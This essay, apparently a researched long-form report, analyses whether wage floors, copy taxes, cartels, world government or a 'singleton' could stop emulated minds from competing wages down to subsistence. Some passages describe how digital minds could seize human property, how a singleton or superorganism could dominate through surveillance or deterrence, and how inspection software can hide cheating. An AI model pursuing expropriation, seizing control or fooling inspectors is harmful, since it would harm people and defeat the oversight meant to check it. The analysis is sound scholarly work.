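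A better defence of human property is that owners protect one another. In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger Guive describes secure property as a focal point in a coordination game, a rule that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to. Such a rule doesn't require affection, shared values or equal force. Guive notes that many hunter-gatherers forced successful hunters to hand over their meat and sometimes killed the stingy ones, so modern respect for property can't simply be human nature. If that respect comes from the usefulness of a stable rule, digital minds might respect property too.

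This is close to Hanson's argument about tall people, and it has the same weak point. A rule against theft is stable if nobody can see where an exception would end, but humans are much easier to tell apart from software than tall people are from short people. Digital owners could agree to take only human property without making their own much less secure, just as governments have often robbed one ethnic group while protecting everyone else's contracts. Such a seizure would be harder if humans and digital minds owned shares in the same companies and had lent each other money, because cancelling the human claims would disrupt everyone's accounts.

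*Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins with a simple test, in which a stronger party takes property if its value, minus the cost of taking it, exceeds what the owner would produce with it. Retired humans produce almost nothing, so only the cost of taking their property protects them. That cost includes damage to a legal system the thieves also use. Taking the property might be worth that damage when humans own 37 per cent of the world, but might not be when they own 0.1 per cent. A smaller share of wealth could therefore make humans a less tempting target, although it would also leave them less to defend themselves with.

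Giving digital minds legal rights could strengthen the shared system. In episode 44 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that AI systems that can sign contracts, own property and sue people would be less likely to attack humanity, because they would have something to lose and a peaceful way to get more. Hanson recommended integration for similar reasons. But minds that can own property can also save and invest, so the policy that makes human property safer would also speed up the decline of the human share.

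## Wage floors, copying limits and other rules short of world government

A single country could try to keep digital workers' wages from falling by setting a minimum wage, capping the number of copies, taxing each copy or banning emulation. Workers with the same skill could also agree to limit their numbers. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* discusses laws against copying briefly, as one of several variations on its main scenario. In his 2012 talk, Hanson said that only "very draconian intervention globally" could stop human wages from falling to the cost of the machines that compete with them.

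### Three ways to reach the same wage

Suppose a billion copies work for their running cost of $1,000 a year, and a government wants them to earn $5,000. Employers will pay that much only if labour becomes scarcer. In the earlier formula, the wage is proportional to L^(−0.4) when other inputs are fixed, so raising it fivefold requires cutting the number of workers by a factor of about 56, to 18 million.

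The government could set a minimum wage of $5,000 a year, issue 18 million licences to run a copy, or tax each copy $4,000 a year. All three rules restrict entry, because nobody can profit by adding another copy at a lower wage. Employers end up with the same 18 million workers at the same wage, and total wages exceed running costs by $72 billion a year. The rules differ mainly in who receives that money.

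A minimum wage could raise digital workers' pay above subsistence, but employers could evade it because hundreds of millions of copies without jobs would accept less. A company could pay the legal minimum of $5,000 and require its workers to rent the computers they run on from a sister company for nearly the same amount. The gross wage would be legal, but net pay would stay at subsistence, so inspectors would have to check hardware rents too. For an AI system, the equivalent rule would be a minimum price for its work, and the extra money would go to its owner.

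Under a licence system, the money goes to the state if it auctions the licences and to the clans if it gives them away. With a tax, the money also goes to the state, and the copies keep no more of their wages than before unless the state returns some of it.

In 1994 Hanson preferred a tax to a ban, partly because total wealth would still grow faster than in a world without uploads, though more slowly than with uploads and no tax. He admitted that politicians would struggle to identify the people who lose out, and that political systems often miss deals that could benefit everyone. The size of the tax is another difficulty. The figures below use the same formula and assume that nobody evades the tax or moves abroad.

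| Tax per copy | Gross wage | Copies at work | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,100 | 788 million | $79 billion |
| $667 | $1,667 | 279 million | $186 billion |
| $4,000 | $5,000 | 18 million | $72 billion |
| $49,000 | $50,000 | 57,000 | $2.8 billion |

The tax that raises the most money leaves wages far too low for a human to live on. A tax high enough to restore a lawyer's old salary of $50,000 raises very little. A government that wants to pay generous benefits to displaced workers would therefore choose a much lower tax than a government that wants to protect their jobs.

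Taxpayers can also leave. A study described in the Cato Institute's *Working Papers* column estimates that the wealth subject to a proposed tax on billionaires' wealth in one American state would shrink by more than half. Losing 41.5 per cent of the billionaires' income tax base would cancel the state's gain. These figures are projections, and the Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank that generally opposes such taxes. An emulation could leave more easily than a billionaire, because it could travel over a communication line instead of having to move house.

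### What inspectors would have to find

Lawmakers would first have to decide what to count. If an emulation costs $1,000 a year to run at human speed, and proportionally more at higher speeds, an employer facing a minimum wage of $5,000 a year per copy could run one copy at five times human speed. Its hardware would cost $5,000 and it would do five people's work, so a human-year of labour would still cost $1,000. Caps and taxes that count copies have the same loophole.

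The rule would have to apply to the time a mind experiences or the computing power it uses. *The Age of Em* describes a similar problem with elections. One vote per emulation works badly, and weighting votes by speed seems feasible but requires intrusive monitoring.

Employers could also hide copies. Hanson told io9 that the higher the minimum wage was above the market wage, the more eager they would be to do so, and that enforcement might have to be draconian. If the minimum were $5,000, a firm that hid 10,000 copies would save $40 million a year.

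How easily people could hide illegal copies depends on the hardware. On the molecular-scale computers that Hanson imagined in 1994, sixty fast minds would draw about as much power as a toaster and do the work of more than 15,000 people. Inspectors could not find such computers by looking for large electricity bills. Hanson thought even a world government might miss some covert copying, especially if people used cryptography to hide it.

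Less efficient hardware would be much easier to find. Hanson expects most emulations to live on specialised machines in a few dense, hot cities, with cooling pipes taking up about half the space. He also describes a way to search private records without exposing them. A copy of a police officer reads them, reports only violations of the law, and then ends. Even so, he thinks it would be hard to manage surveillance strong enough to limit copying worldwide.

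In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson predicted that without global and draconian enforcement, a sprawling black market would emerge. He expected huge numbers of cheap robots to exist anyway, with only their legal status in doubt.

A black market would have to be very large to undo the effect of a copying limit on wages. If 18 million legal copies earn $5,000 each, another 1.8 million hidden copies would lower the wage by only about 4 per cent. Halving the wage would take more than four hidden copies for every legal one. A government could tolerate a fair amount of cheating, though not on the scale Hanson expects.

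Hanson also considered a law requiring robots to be "born" with enough wealth for a life of leisure. An income of $5,000 a year takes an endowment of $100,000 at a 5 per cent return but only about $11,000 at 45 per cent, so the law would deter less copying in a fast-growing economy. Investors might also get around the law by copying minds that promise to return the money. The law would have to make such promises unenforceable, but a loyal copy might still repay.

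### Whether a ban would make things worse

A ban on emulation would prevent the new workers from existing, at least within one country's borders, but another country would probably go ahead. Hanson also argued in 1994 that delay would make the eventual change more sudden and more unequal, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

If computer prices halved every two years, hardware would be 32 times cheaper by the end of a ten-year ban. A copy that would have cost $1,000 a year to run at the start would cost $31. Employers would then have a reason to replace workers in nearly every trade at once. The first people scanned could also run very fast from the start, gain experience before anyone else and fill most jobs with their copies. Hanson imagined billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads doing almost all the work.

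This argument depends on what the ban covers. *The Age of Em* predicts that if cheap computers are the last requirement for emulation, the transition will be broad and people will see it coming, but if models of brain cells are last, it will be narrow and surprise everyone. A ban on brain research while chips improve would therefore risk the sudden change that Hanson fears, while limits on computing power would be less likely to cause it.

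Delay can also be useful. Ten more years would give people more time to diversify their savings, as Hanson advises. He also thought that delaying machines that build objects atom by atom would make their arrival less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would have time to catch up. His case against delay is reasonable for a narrow ban on emulation research, but it doesn't apply to slowing technology in general.

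### Cartels

Workers could limit their own numbers without the state's help. The book's wage forecast assumes that emulations "have not organized to avoid competing with each other", according to a passage quoted by Econlib. Members of such a cartel would have to enforce the agreement themselves, and each would profit from breaking it.

If ten clans each supply 1,000 lawyers and demand follows the same formula as before, the most profitable wage for the clans as a group is about $1,667, for the same reason that a tax of $667 raises the most revenue. Each clan earns $667 per copy above running costs, or $667,000 a year. If one clan secretly doubles its copies, the wage falls to about $1,604 and that clan's profit rises to $1.2 million. If all ten double their copies, the wage falls to $1,263 and each clan's profit falls to $526,000.

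Even a cartel whose members never broke ranks would not push wages close to $50,000 in this example, because it would lose too much business. A cartel could charge more in a trade whose customers have no good alternative, at least until outsiders trained for that trade.

Some features of Hanson's scenario would help a cartel detect cheating. The 1,000 or so dominant clans would know one another very well and discriminate against less common clans. Clans would also handle labour negotiations for their members. The Bayesian Investor review of *The Age of Em* takes him to mean that emulations could restrain wage competition somewhat, but less than they would like. A government could strengthen a cartel by making membership compulsory, as many countries do for doctors, but the law would apply only within that government's borders.

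### How quickly permissive places would overtake the rest

Hanson told io9 that competition would select against places whose rules put them at a disadvantage. If most governments were slow and cautious, the emulation economy would grow in the few places that welcomed it, and those places "would soon dominate the world". His essay for IEEE Spectrum describes a precedent from about 10,000 years ago, when a few of the four million people then alive took up farming and their communities soon contained most of the world's population.

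Consider a world in which areas that restrict copying produce 90 per cent of output and grow by 10 per cent a year. The rest grow by 45 per cent, as in Hanson's main growth model. With continuous compounding, the two are equal when

e^((0.45 − 0.10)t) = 9

which happens after about 6.3 years. After another 6.3 years, the permissive areas produce 90 per cent of output. The table shows how the date changes under other assumptions. In every row, the restricting areas grow by 10 per cent a year.

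| Assumption | Growth of permissive areas | Years until they overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 45% | 6.3 |
| They start with 1% of output instead of 10% | 45% | 13 |
| Economy doubles every month | 832% | 0.3 |
| Smaller growth gap | 15% | 44 |
| Ten-year chip embargo | 12%, then 45% | 16 |
| Permanent chip embargo | 12% | 110 |

How soon permissive areas overtake restricted ones depends much less on their starting size than on the difference in growth rates. If nine tenths of the permissive areas adopted the restrictions, the rest would take only twice as long to overtake. A rule that slows growth only slightly, such as a small copy tax, could last for generations, but it would also raise wages very little.

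An embargo on advanced chips could work at first because very few companies make them. The restricting countries would have to keep control of those companies and stop smuggling, and the permissive areas would have a strong incentive to build their own factories. That might take many years, but an embargo that eventually failed would delay competition from those areas only for about as long as it lasted.

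*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson 2025) analyses a related race in which several countries want to develop AI and one is ahead. Countries that grow at the same rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth keeps accelerating, an early lead can widen until the leader produces more than 99 per cent of world output. According to Forethought's summary, the leader could do this, but only if it tried hard. Countries that limit copying would presumably be easier to outgrow than countries trying to catch up.

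Davidson sets aside the possibility of military intervention. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that even a small nation with a large head start could outgrow everyone else if others don't attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo. In the original example, the restricting countries' economy starts nine times as large as the permissive areas' but is only about three times as large after three years, so the restricting countries would have to decide quickly if they meant to use force.

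Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade shows how long enforcement can take even for a strong state. Britain banned the trade for its own subjects in 1807, pressed other governments to sign treaties and sent its navy to seize slave ships. Traders sailed under other flags, and the trade to Brazil continued on a large scale until 1850, when British warships entered Brazilian harbours and Brazil began to enforce its own ban. The trade to Cuba lasted into the 1860s. Britain could keep trying because it remained the leading naval power throughout, whereas countries that restrict copying would fall further behind other countries every year.

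Permissive places might be rare. In *The World Forager Elite*, Hanson complains that policies vary far too little between countries because governments conform to the views of a worldwide elite. He adds, citing the economist John Nye, that only a few nations can pursue a new technology in its early years. Those nations set the first rules, and cautious regulators elsewhere may hesitate to defy them. If the first countries able to make emulations limited copying, others might follow without any treaty. This would delay the race, but it would still start if a single country allowed unlimited copying.

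Countries with these restrictions can be overtaken without their wages falling, but wages do fall if employers can buy the same work from abroad. A law firm in a country with a copy cap could send its contracts to emulated lawyers elsewhere, so the cap would protect workers only if the country also restricted imports of digital services. With that barrier, the country could keep its wages high while its share of world output shrank, as long as nobody conquered it.

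### Wei Dai's list and the case for strong defence

In a series of blog posts, Hanson called it likely that the average person will live close to subsistence in the long run. Wei Dai responded in 2009 with a list of six ways to avoid that outcome. He argued more broadly that people should look hard for alternatives before treating any distant outcome as inevitable. Hanson replied to some of his suggestions.

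| Suggestion | How it would work | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|---|
| World government | One authority limits population everywhere | None in this exchange |
| Strong defence | Territories limit their own numbers and keep others out | Incomes could be high there, but the global median might not be |
| Non-human capital | Nations with too many people and too few machines lose power | Wei Dai should learn more growth theory |
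| Unlimited growth | Physics or the nature of value turns out to allow it | Current physics suggests limits, though he can't prove them |
| Competing ideas | Ideas that divert resources from children spread fastest | Having children may be a good way to spread ideas |
| Recurring disasters | War, disease or something stranger keeps numbers down | None in this exchange |

Wei Dai argued that nations fall behind if they spend too much on raising people and too little on machines, so competition could favour population limits. He believed this was why China adopted its one-child policy. China did limit births from about 1980 to 2015 without any other country's agreement, and its economy grew unusually fast. But birth rates had already been falling, and parents left millions of children unregistered.

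Birth limits are also a poor guide to limits on copying. A state that limits births saves money at first, because children cost money for about two decades before they earn any. Limiting copies would reduce output immediately, since a copy can cover its own costs almost at once.

Strong defence is the most relevant of the six here because it requires no world agreement. Wei Dai meant technologies and doctrines such as mutually assured destruction, the threat to destroy any attacker in return. These could let nations, and perhaps even tribes and families, limit their own populations while holding off invaders and immigrants. To keep out immigrants, a society of emulations would also have to control what enters over the network.

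The defence would have to hold against much larger opponents. In the original example, the permissive economy is about 120 times as large as the restricting one after 20 years. No conventional army could hold off an opponent that size, though a nuclear deterrent might. Hanson wrote in 1994 that uploads would make soldiers cheaper, but that this does little to settle whether attack or defence is less expensive. So the emulation scenario does not rule out strong defence.

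A defended territory would still have to stop unlimited copying inside its borders. Another participant in the discussion compared this to the human body, where chemical signals limit how much healthy cells divide and the immune system kills most cells that keep dividing anyway. Such controls might work indefinitely if a society could add new ones faster than people found ways around them.

Hanson conceded that nations with strong defences might keep their own median income high, but said this would not keep the global median high. The median is the income of the person in the middle, so it can fall to subsistence even if almost all of the world's income goes to comfortable people.

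For example, suppose everyone in the protected territories receives $50,000 a year and everyone in the permissive ones receives $1,000. If the permissive territories have just 2 per cent of world income, they contain slightly more than half of all minds. The global median is then $1,000, while the average is about $25,000. Wei Dai thought that strong defence would keep the global median high if something else led a large majority of nations to limit their populations. With copying, the median might still be low, since a few small territories could contain most of the world's minds.

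Wei Dai asked why Hanson made predictions about the median. Hanson answered that theory gives clearer predictions about medians than about averages. Wei Dai called it a bias to choose a measure because it is easy to predict, when people may care more about the average. He pointed out that one person with half of the world's income could preserve much of nature alone, even if everyone else lived at subsistence.

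Hanson's reply is correct about the global median. But a government deciding whether to limit copying would probably care more about incomes within its own borders, and Hanson accepts that strong defence could keep those high.

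## A single world authority, and copies that act as one

If a limit on copying applied everywhere, employers could not avoid it by hiring from a permissive country, and no country could outgrow the others by ignoring it. A "singleton" could impose such a limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls major matters such as taxes and the division of territory.

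The term "singleton" covers more than world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also includes a moral code whose followers favor one another, if so many people follow it that everyone else gains by joining. People in a singleton could still run companies, vote and pursue their own goals. However, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

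According to Bostrom, these arrangements can all solve global coordination problems. Unlimited copying could be one such problem, because each clan or country gains by adding workers even if nearly all of them would prefer that nobody did.

### What competition could remove

Bostrom warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that unrestrained competition could eliminate most of what makes lives worth living, a concern that goes beyond low pay. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) lists happiness, conscious experience and humour among the things at risk in Bostrom's account.

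If running an emulation costs $1,000 a year and competition has pushed pay for a full year's work down to $1,000, an emulation that spends a tenth of its working time on music earns $900 and can't pay for its computer. Music therefore disappears even if everybody likes it. Hanson expects selection to remove frills like this, and in Bostrom's most extreme case it removes consciousness too.

A singleton could respond by changing which minds succeed. Bostrom calls this reshaping the fitness function. In this example, a tax of about $111 a year on every emulation that doesn't make music would raise pay for a full year's work to $1,111, enough for the musical emulation to earn the $1,000 it needs. A single country that tried this would lose business to countries without the tax.

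Competition has spread a worse way of life at least once. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Assadi calls a similar future "evolutionary", meaning that competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

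He adds that such a future need not be bad, since competition also produced much of what is good today. The history of farming makes Bostrom's general worry reasonable, but it isn't evidence for the extreme case. Nobody knows whether a mind without conscious experience could do a person's work, or do it more cheaply.

Assadi names two alternatives to world government: strong agreements between independent states, and defences so good that a group can ignore its rivals. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a self-enforcing agreement, so of the two, only strong defence is an alternative to his remedy, and it protects only the people behind it.

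### What a singleton would have to control

A singleton would have to find unlicensed copies in order to hold wages above running cost. A black market of constant size would do little harm, as the earlier figures on copying limits showed, but one that reinvested its profits could be dangerous. If 1,000 hidden copies doubled their number every month, there would be about a billion after 20 months. They would need a lot of hardware, so inspectors could watch chip factories and power stations as well as the copies. Bostrom expects better surveillance, lie detection and AI to make central control easier, and encryption to make it harder.

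The limit would also have to apply everywhere and to last, and lasting may be the hardest requirement. If the singleton had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of collapsing or abandoning its limit, the limit would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 million. Assadi notes that even a million years is only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life. Once the limit ended, copying could resume and push wages back down.

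The risk could change over time, though. Human governments change partly because leaders die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi observes that AI systems need not age, that error correction could preserve their goals, and that operators could reset a system whose goals had drifted. Bostrom thinks a future singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and mind control became good enough to stop any internal challenge. That stability would make a limit on copying permanent, along with the singleton's other policies.

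### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes two ways a singleton could form in a world that already has many powerful digital minds. A further leap in technology might give one of them a decisive lead, or they might unite by treaty. Shulman's paper explains how copying could help with both.

Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Some people might join one because they think a person survives as long as a close enough copy does. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that the question didn't cover cases where one of two copies ends and the other carries on. An emulation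 that thinks deletion is death might still accept it, as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for a country.

This willingness would be very profitable. A clan could record a member when it is most alert, start a fresh copy from the recording for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. The clan could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best and delete the rest.

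If these methods double the work a clan gets from each computer, work that used to cost $1,000 now costs the clan $500. If the clan makes as many copies as it can, the price of the work falls to $500, and emulations that refuse deletion can no longer afford their computers. But Shulman expects a clan with shared values to limit its own numbers without help from the law. It could then charge slightly less than $1,000, take most of the market, and keep nearly $500 on each sale.

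Copies that act as one can therefore keep the gross wage above running cost, although the profit goes to the clan's projects and a typical member may exist for only an hour. The profit lasts until another clan learns to do the same. Clans then face the same competition that individual workers faced before. Any productivity gain lets a clan expand enormously, and a clan that falls behind may be unable to pay for its hardware. Shulman fears that clans would then have to alter their members' minds to raise output, even at the risk of insanity or changed values.

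War could change in a similar way. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack, but only by losing 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. If those inhabitants want to live, the attack is a disaster for them too. For a superorganism, the loss would be like an ordinary day's deletions on a larger scale. If it could double its population every month, it would recover in a little over three months. Nuclear deterrence might otherwise let a small territory keep its own limits on copying, but it would be much less reliable against such an opponent.

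Shulman invented the 90 per cent figure, and the example leaves out how long rebuilding factories and power stations would take. It still shows a weakness in deterrence, which works only if the other side has something it is afraid to lose.

In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to any intelligent program that could replace human workers. Developers of AI systems would need training that reliably gave every copy the same aims, though they might not have to look for a person with unusual views about death.

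### A treaty that copies enforce

Superorganisms could also establish a singleton without a war. Two states that distrust each other can't safely agree to limit copying unless each can inspect the other, but inspectors might steal military secrets.

Shulman suggests inspection teams of copies from both sides. The teams would run inside a program whose code anyone could read, and both sides could examine everything sent to the teams. Each member could raise the alarm independently, but only through short public messages that left no room for hidden codes. After an inspection, the operators would restore the team from an earlier recording, so its members would forget whatever else they had seen. More states could join until the scheme covered the world.

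The same method could supply a reliable police force. Officials who start each shift from the same recording have little time to become corrupt or change their minds, and there could be one of them for every other resident. Shulman writes that such a force might protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny.

The inspection scheme depends on a program both sides can trust, and being able to read its code may not be enough to justify that trust. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest about nuclear disarmament, in which contestants had to write inspection software that looked legitimate to expert judges but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program changed how many bytes of data the check compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A state could then get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Languages that allow mathematical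 proofs about a program might have prevented this trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved.

Shulman's inspectors would at least be intelligent and might notice something odd. But they would also be software, so a hidden flaw could change what they see or remember.

### Why Hanson expects many rival clans

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepted that copies trained for the same work would find it somewhat easier to cooperate, and that organisations of emulations might be larger than human ones, but he saw no reason why they should grow to include the whole world.

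His main evidence is a pattern in nature and human history. The parts of a brain share values more closely than the members of a family or species, and the members of a team share them more closely than the members of a nation. Successful groups often enforce loyalty on a small scale but achieve much less of it on a large one. Shared values don't guarantee coordinated action, since people who want the same thing can still work together badly.

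Hanson also doubts that a mind's values are like a small file that a clan could keep identical in every copy. As copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. If the clan avoids this by always restarting from one recording, it loses what its other members learned. There may be no way to merge a thousand specialists into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than that job's specialist.

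For example, suppose fresh copies do twice as much work per computer as ordinary emulations, but specialists who keep learning become 5 per cent more productive with each year of experience. The specialists catch up after about 14 years, or five days at 1,000 times human speed. The clan could save new recordings as its members learn, as Shulman proposes, but longer periods of learning also leave more time for loyalties to drift.

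Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits Shulman describes. A copy could agree, before it starts running, that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. Emulations would need property rights anyway for protection from other clans, and applying the same rules within a clan would take little extra effort.

This answer works well for firms, which can go to court, but much less well for states, because two armed powers can't rely much on a contract that nobody can enforce. Shulman's inspectors are meant for that situation. Hanson's pattern is also stronger evidence against one enormous clan than against a treaty among several. Many rival clans therefore seem more likely than a single one, but they could still set up a singleton together.

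### A singleton that wants more minds

Assadi writes that a world government would make it possible to avoid an evolutionary future but would not necessarily prevent one. The government would also have to want to limit copying, and it might instead want more of it.

Even when competition has pushed wages down to running cost, owners of land and other inputs still receive their share of output, which was 40 per cent in the earlier example where output is proportional to L^0.6. A singleton that wanted as many minds as possible could spend this share on running more of them. If those other inputs are fixed and need no upkeep, the number of minds it could support, compared with the competitive market, is

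(1 ÷ 0.6)^(1/0.4) ≈ 3.6

There would be 3.6 times as many minds, and all output would go to their upkeep. Not even landowners or retired humans would have anything to spare, so average income would be lower than under unrestrained competition.

Rulers might choose this on moral grounds, if they thought that every additional life worth living made the world better. Selection could also produce rulers who would choose it, because it favours minds that are willing to copy themselves for very low pay. A democratic singleton that formed late might therefore have a majority against any limit on copying. Assadi argues more generally that competition can change what decision-makers want, so a later chance to choose the future comes too late to undo that change.

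Shulman proposes carefully selecting, testing and training the first emulations, so that the superorganisms and any singleton that follow have values closer to human ones. This would have to happen early, when competition would already be rewarding people who took less care.

### Limits on Earth but not among the stars

Space colonies could also escape a singleton's control. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models colonists who send small ships he calls seeds from star to star. He assumes that colonists vary in what they want, that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed systems, and that the race goes on long enough for the fastest strategies to take over the frontier.

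Suppose a colony launches N seeds and, on average, one in A survives the trip. Each colony then founds N/A new ones. If this number were above one at the front of the wave, colonists could leave a little sooner with fewer seeds and still pull ahead. The race therefore speeds up until N/A falls to one, and almost every seed dies on the way.

Colonists who spend resources on anything other than expansion fall behind. If seeds take 20 years to travel ten light years, and colonies grow for 30 years before launching more, the frontier moves ten light years every 50 years. Colonists who spend some of their output on comfort might need 35 years to prepare, so they take 55 years to cover the same distance. After 100,000 years they are about 1,800 light years behind, and others have claimed the stars in between.

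Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, describes the result as a hard life with few luxuries, although he thinks the colonists could still find value and happiness in it. He sees at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants well, so he offers the scenario more as a baseline than as a prediction.

According to the paper, a singleton would have to be in place before growth and innovation near Earth slow down. Until then, the economy near Earth can supply richer and more advanced forces to pursue colonists who break the rules. After that, nobody can catch colonists who left early and travel as fast as technology allows. Every colony would also have to enforce the singleton's rules on its neighbours and descendants. If output doubled every 18 months, growth might reach its limits within centuries, which would leave little time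 to establish a singleton.

Competition might not be so severe. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's settlers travel short distances and go through many generations, which gives selection time to work. Crossing 100,000 light years, ten light years at a time, would take 10,000 generations. Settlers who could travel much further in one trip would need few generations, and their strategies might be different.

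Assadi also discusses an argument, which he traces to Shulman, that patient colonists could expand as fast as anyone else and turn to what they really value once they were safe from rivals. A singleton could perhaps give every departing seed instructions to do this, which would add almost no weight. The plan would work only if the colonists kept to it for a very long time and could then defend what they had claimed.

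Unrestrained colonies would not necessarily ruin life on Earth. Hanson assumes that a settled system can defend itself against arriving seeds with few resources, though perhaps not against weapons fired from far away. An authority governing Earth might keep incomes there high while most minds elsewhere had almost nothing to spare.

### Competition inside the singleton

Even complete control over copying would leave groups of minds with reasons to compete. In the earlier example, there are 18 million licences to run a copy, each worth $4,000 a year above running cost. If officials decide who receives them, clans will lobby, exchange favours and make expensive displays of loyalty. A clan gains from spending anything up to $4,000 a year to win a licence. If all the clans do this, they could use up most of the $72 billion a year that the limit was supposed to protect, leaving their members with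 little more than their upkeep.

An auction would avoid some of this waste, but the money would go to the state, and groups could compete over how it was spent. If each copy had a vote, clans would also want more licences to gain more votes, and two large clans might agree to raise the limit for both. A singleton would have to control competition for political influence as well as for work.

### The dangers of a single authority

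Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, but he also sets out the main objection to one, which is that no other states would exist to check it if it went bad. When there are many states and one goes bad, others may overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees, and its people can see that life is better elsewhere. Trying to create a singleton by force while other powers could fight back might itself cause a catastrophe.

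Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable. It could not borrow ideas from freer countries, but without rivals it would not need to. It could even stagnate on purpose, since avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes are safe. Shulman's identical officials would make such a state harder to overthrow.

Hanson worries that a world government would decay. Organisms, firms, legal systems and large software systems all seem to decay with age, and without competitors nothing would replace a government that had stopped working well. Caplan worries instead that a singleton would last too long. Decay might bring it down and let unrestrained copying begin again, but it could also decay for centuries without falling.

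A good singleton might reduce these dangers by keeping a variety of societies within it, as Bostrom suggests, but it would have to stop those societies from racing to add copies again. Assadi thinks it may be more promising to promote cooperation between independent states than a world government.

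## Why forecasts assume no global coordination

A lasting global limit on copying could keep wages above running cost, so forecasters who predict subsistence wages have to assume there won't be one. They usually treat this as the default, but "default" can mean at least three things, and each needs a different kind of support.

Suppose engineers warn a town that its river will flood within ten years. The most probable outcome may be that the council builds a dyke and the town stays dry. In the no-effort baseline, nobody does anything special about the warning and the town floods. A hydrologist might also describe the flood because it is the tractable case, as she has good equations for water and none for town councils. Her forecast could be a useful warning and sound hydrology without being likely to come true.

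### What Hanson claims

Hanson mostly claims to describe the no-effort baseline. In a passage of his book quoted by Econlib, he looks first for "what is likely to happen if no special effort is made to avoid it", because people can't usefully discuss which way to push the future until they know where it would go without a push. He adds that they shouldn't overestimate their ability to push. This brings him closer to predicting the most probable outcome, because if pushing rarely works, the baseline will probably happen anyway.

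On the website for *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson says he chose details for his scenario that were either the most likely or simple enough to support further analysis. One example is that markets are usually competitive, with little regulation. Simplicity is a good reason to start with that assumption, but it isn't evidence that governments would leave copying unregulated.

Hanson discusses tractability most openly in a 2015 research proposal, filed with George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*. He distinguishes "unipolar" futures, in which one actor or tight coalition dominates, from "multipolar" ones, in which many independent actors have influence, and writes that economics focuses mainly on the multipolar kind. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) makes a similar point about biology. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but they compete on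 larger scales, and this lack of coordination lets biologists use natural selection to predict behaviour.

Hanson has also estimated that his analysis would usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent overall, as quoted in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex. These figures imply that the assumptions have roughly a one in three chance of holding if the analysis is useless whenever they fail, and a lower chance if it would sometimes be useful anyway.

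The main assumption is that cheap emulations arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, so these odds don't measure how likely Hanson thinks global coordination is. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, he called emulation plausible enough to consider, but not obviously going to happen. His remark that only draconian global intervention could keep human wages up is better evidence that he expects coordination to fail.

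### Why he expects societies to fail

In a passage quoted by Econlib, Hanson acknowledges that his book assumes societies will mostly fail to prevent outcomes many people would regret, including robots that dominate the world and humans who can't earn wages. He says this breaks a taboo, because once people see something as a problem that society should solve, they accept descriptions of failure only as a way to frighten others into trying harder.

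Overcoming Bias' *Long Views Are Competitive* makes a related criticism of people who claim to think about the distant future. It argues that they mostly debate what they collectively want and pay little attention to the constraints that competition would put on them.

The taboo may well explain why there are so few careful descriptions of failure, and it is a good reason to write one. But it is not evidence of how often societies fail. We need cases to judge that, and the evidence from them is mixed.

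In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Both countries later signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, worked much better. Every member of the United Nations joined, and production of these chemicals has fallen by more than 95 per cent. When a banned chemical began to reappear in the atmosphere in the 2010s, scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

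The limits on ozone-destroying chemicals show that binding global limits are possible. But manufacturers had affordable substitutes for those chemicals, and anyone with the right instruments could detect cheating by measuring the air. A limit on copying would require people to give up much larger profits, and hidden copies would be harder to find.

### Effort is part of the forecast

The Montreal Protocol also illustrates a problem with the no-effort baseline, since predicting what will happen requires predicting how much effort people will make. A forecast from 1985 that assumed no new regulation would have predicted severe damage to the ozone layer. Despite correct chemistry, it would have been wrong about the future, partly because governments acted in response to such forecasts.

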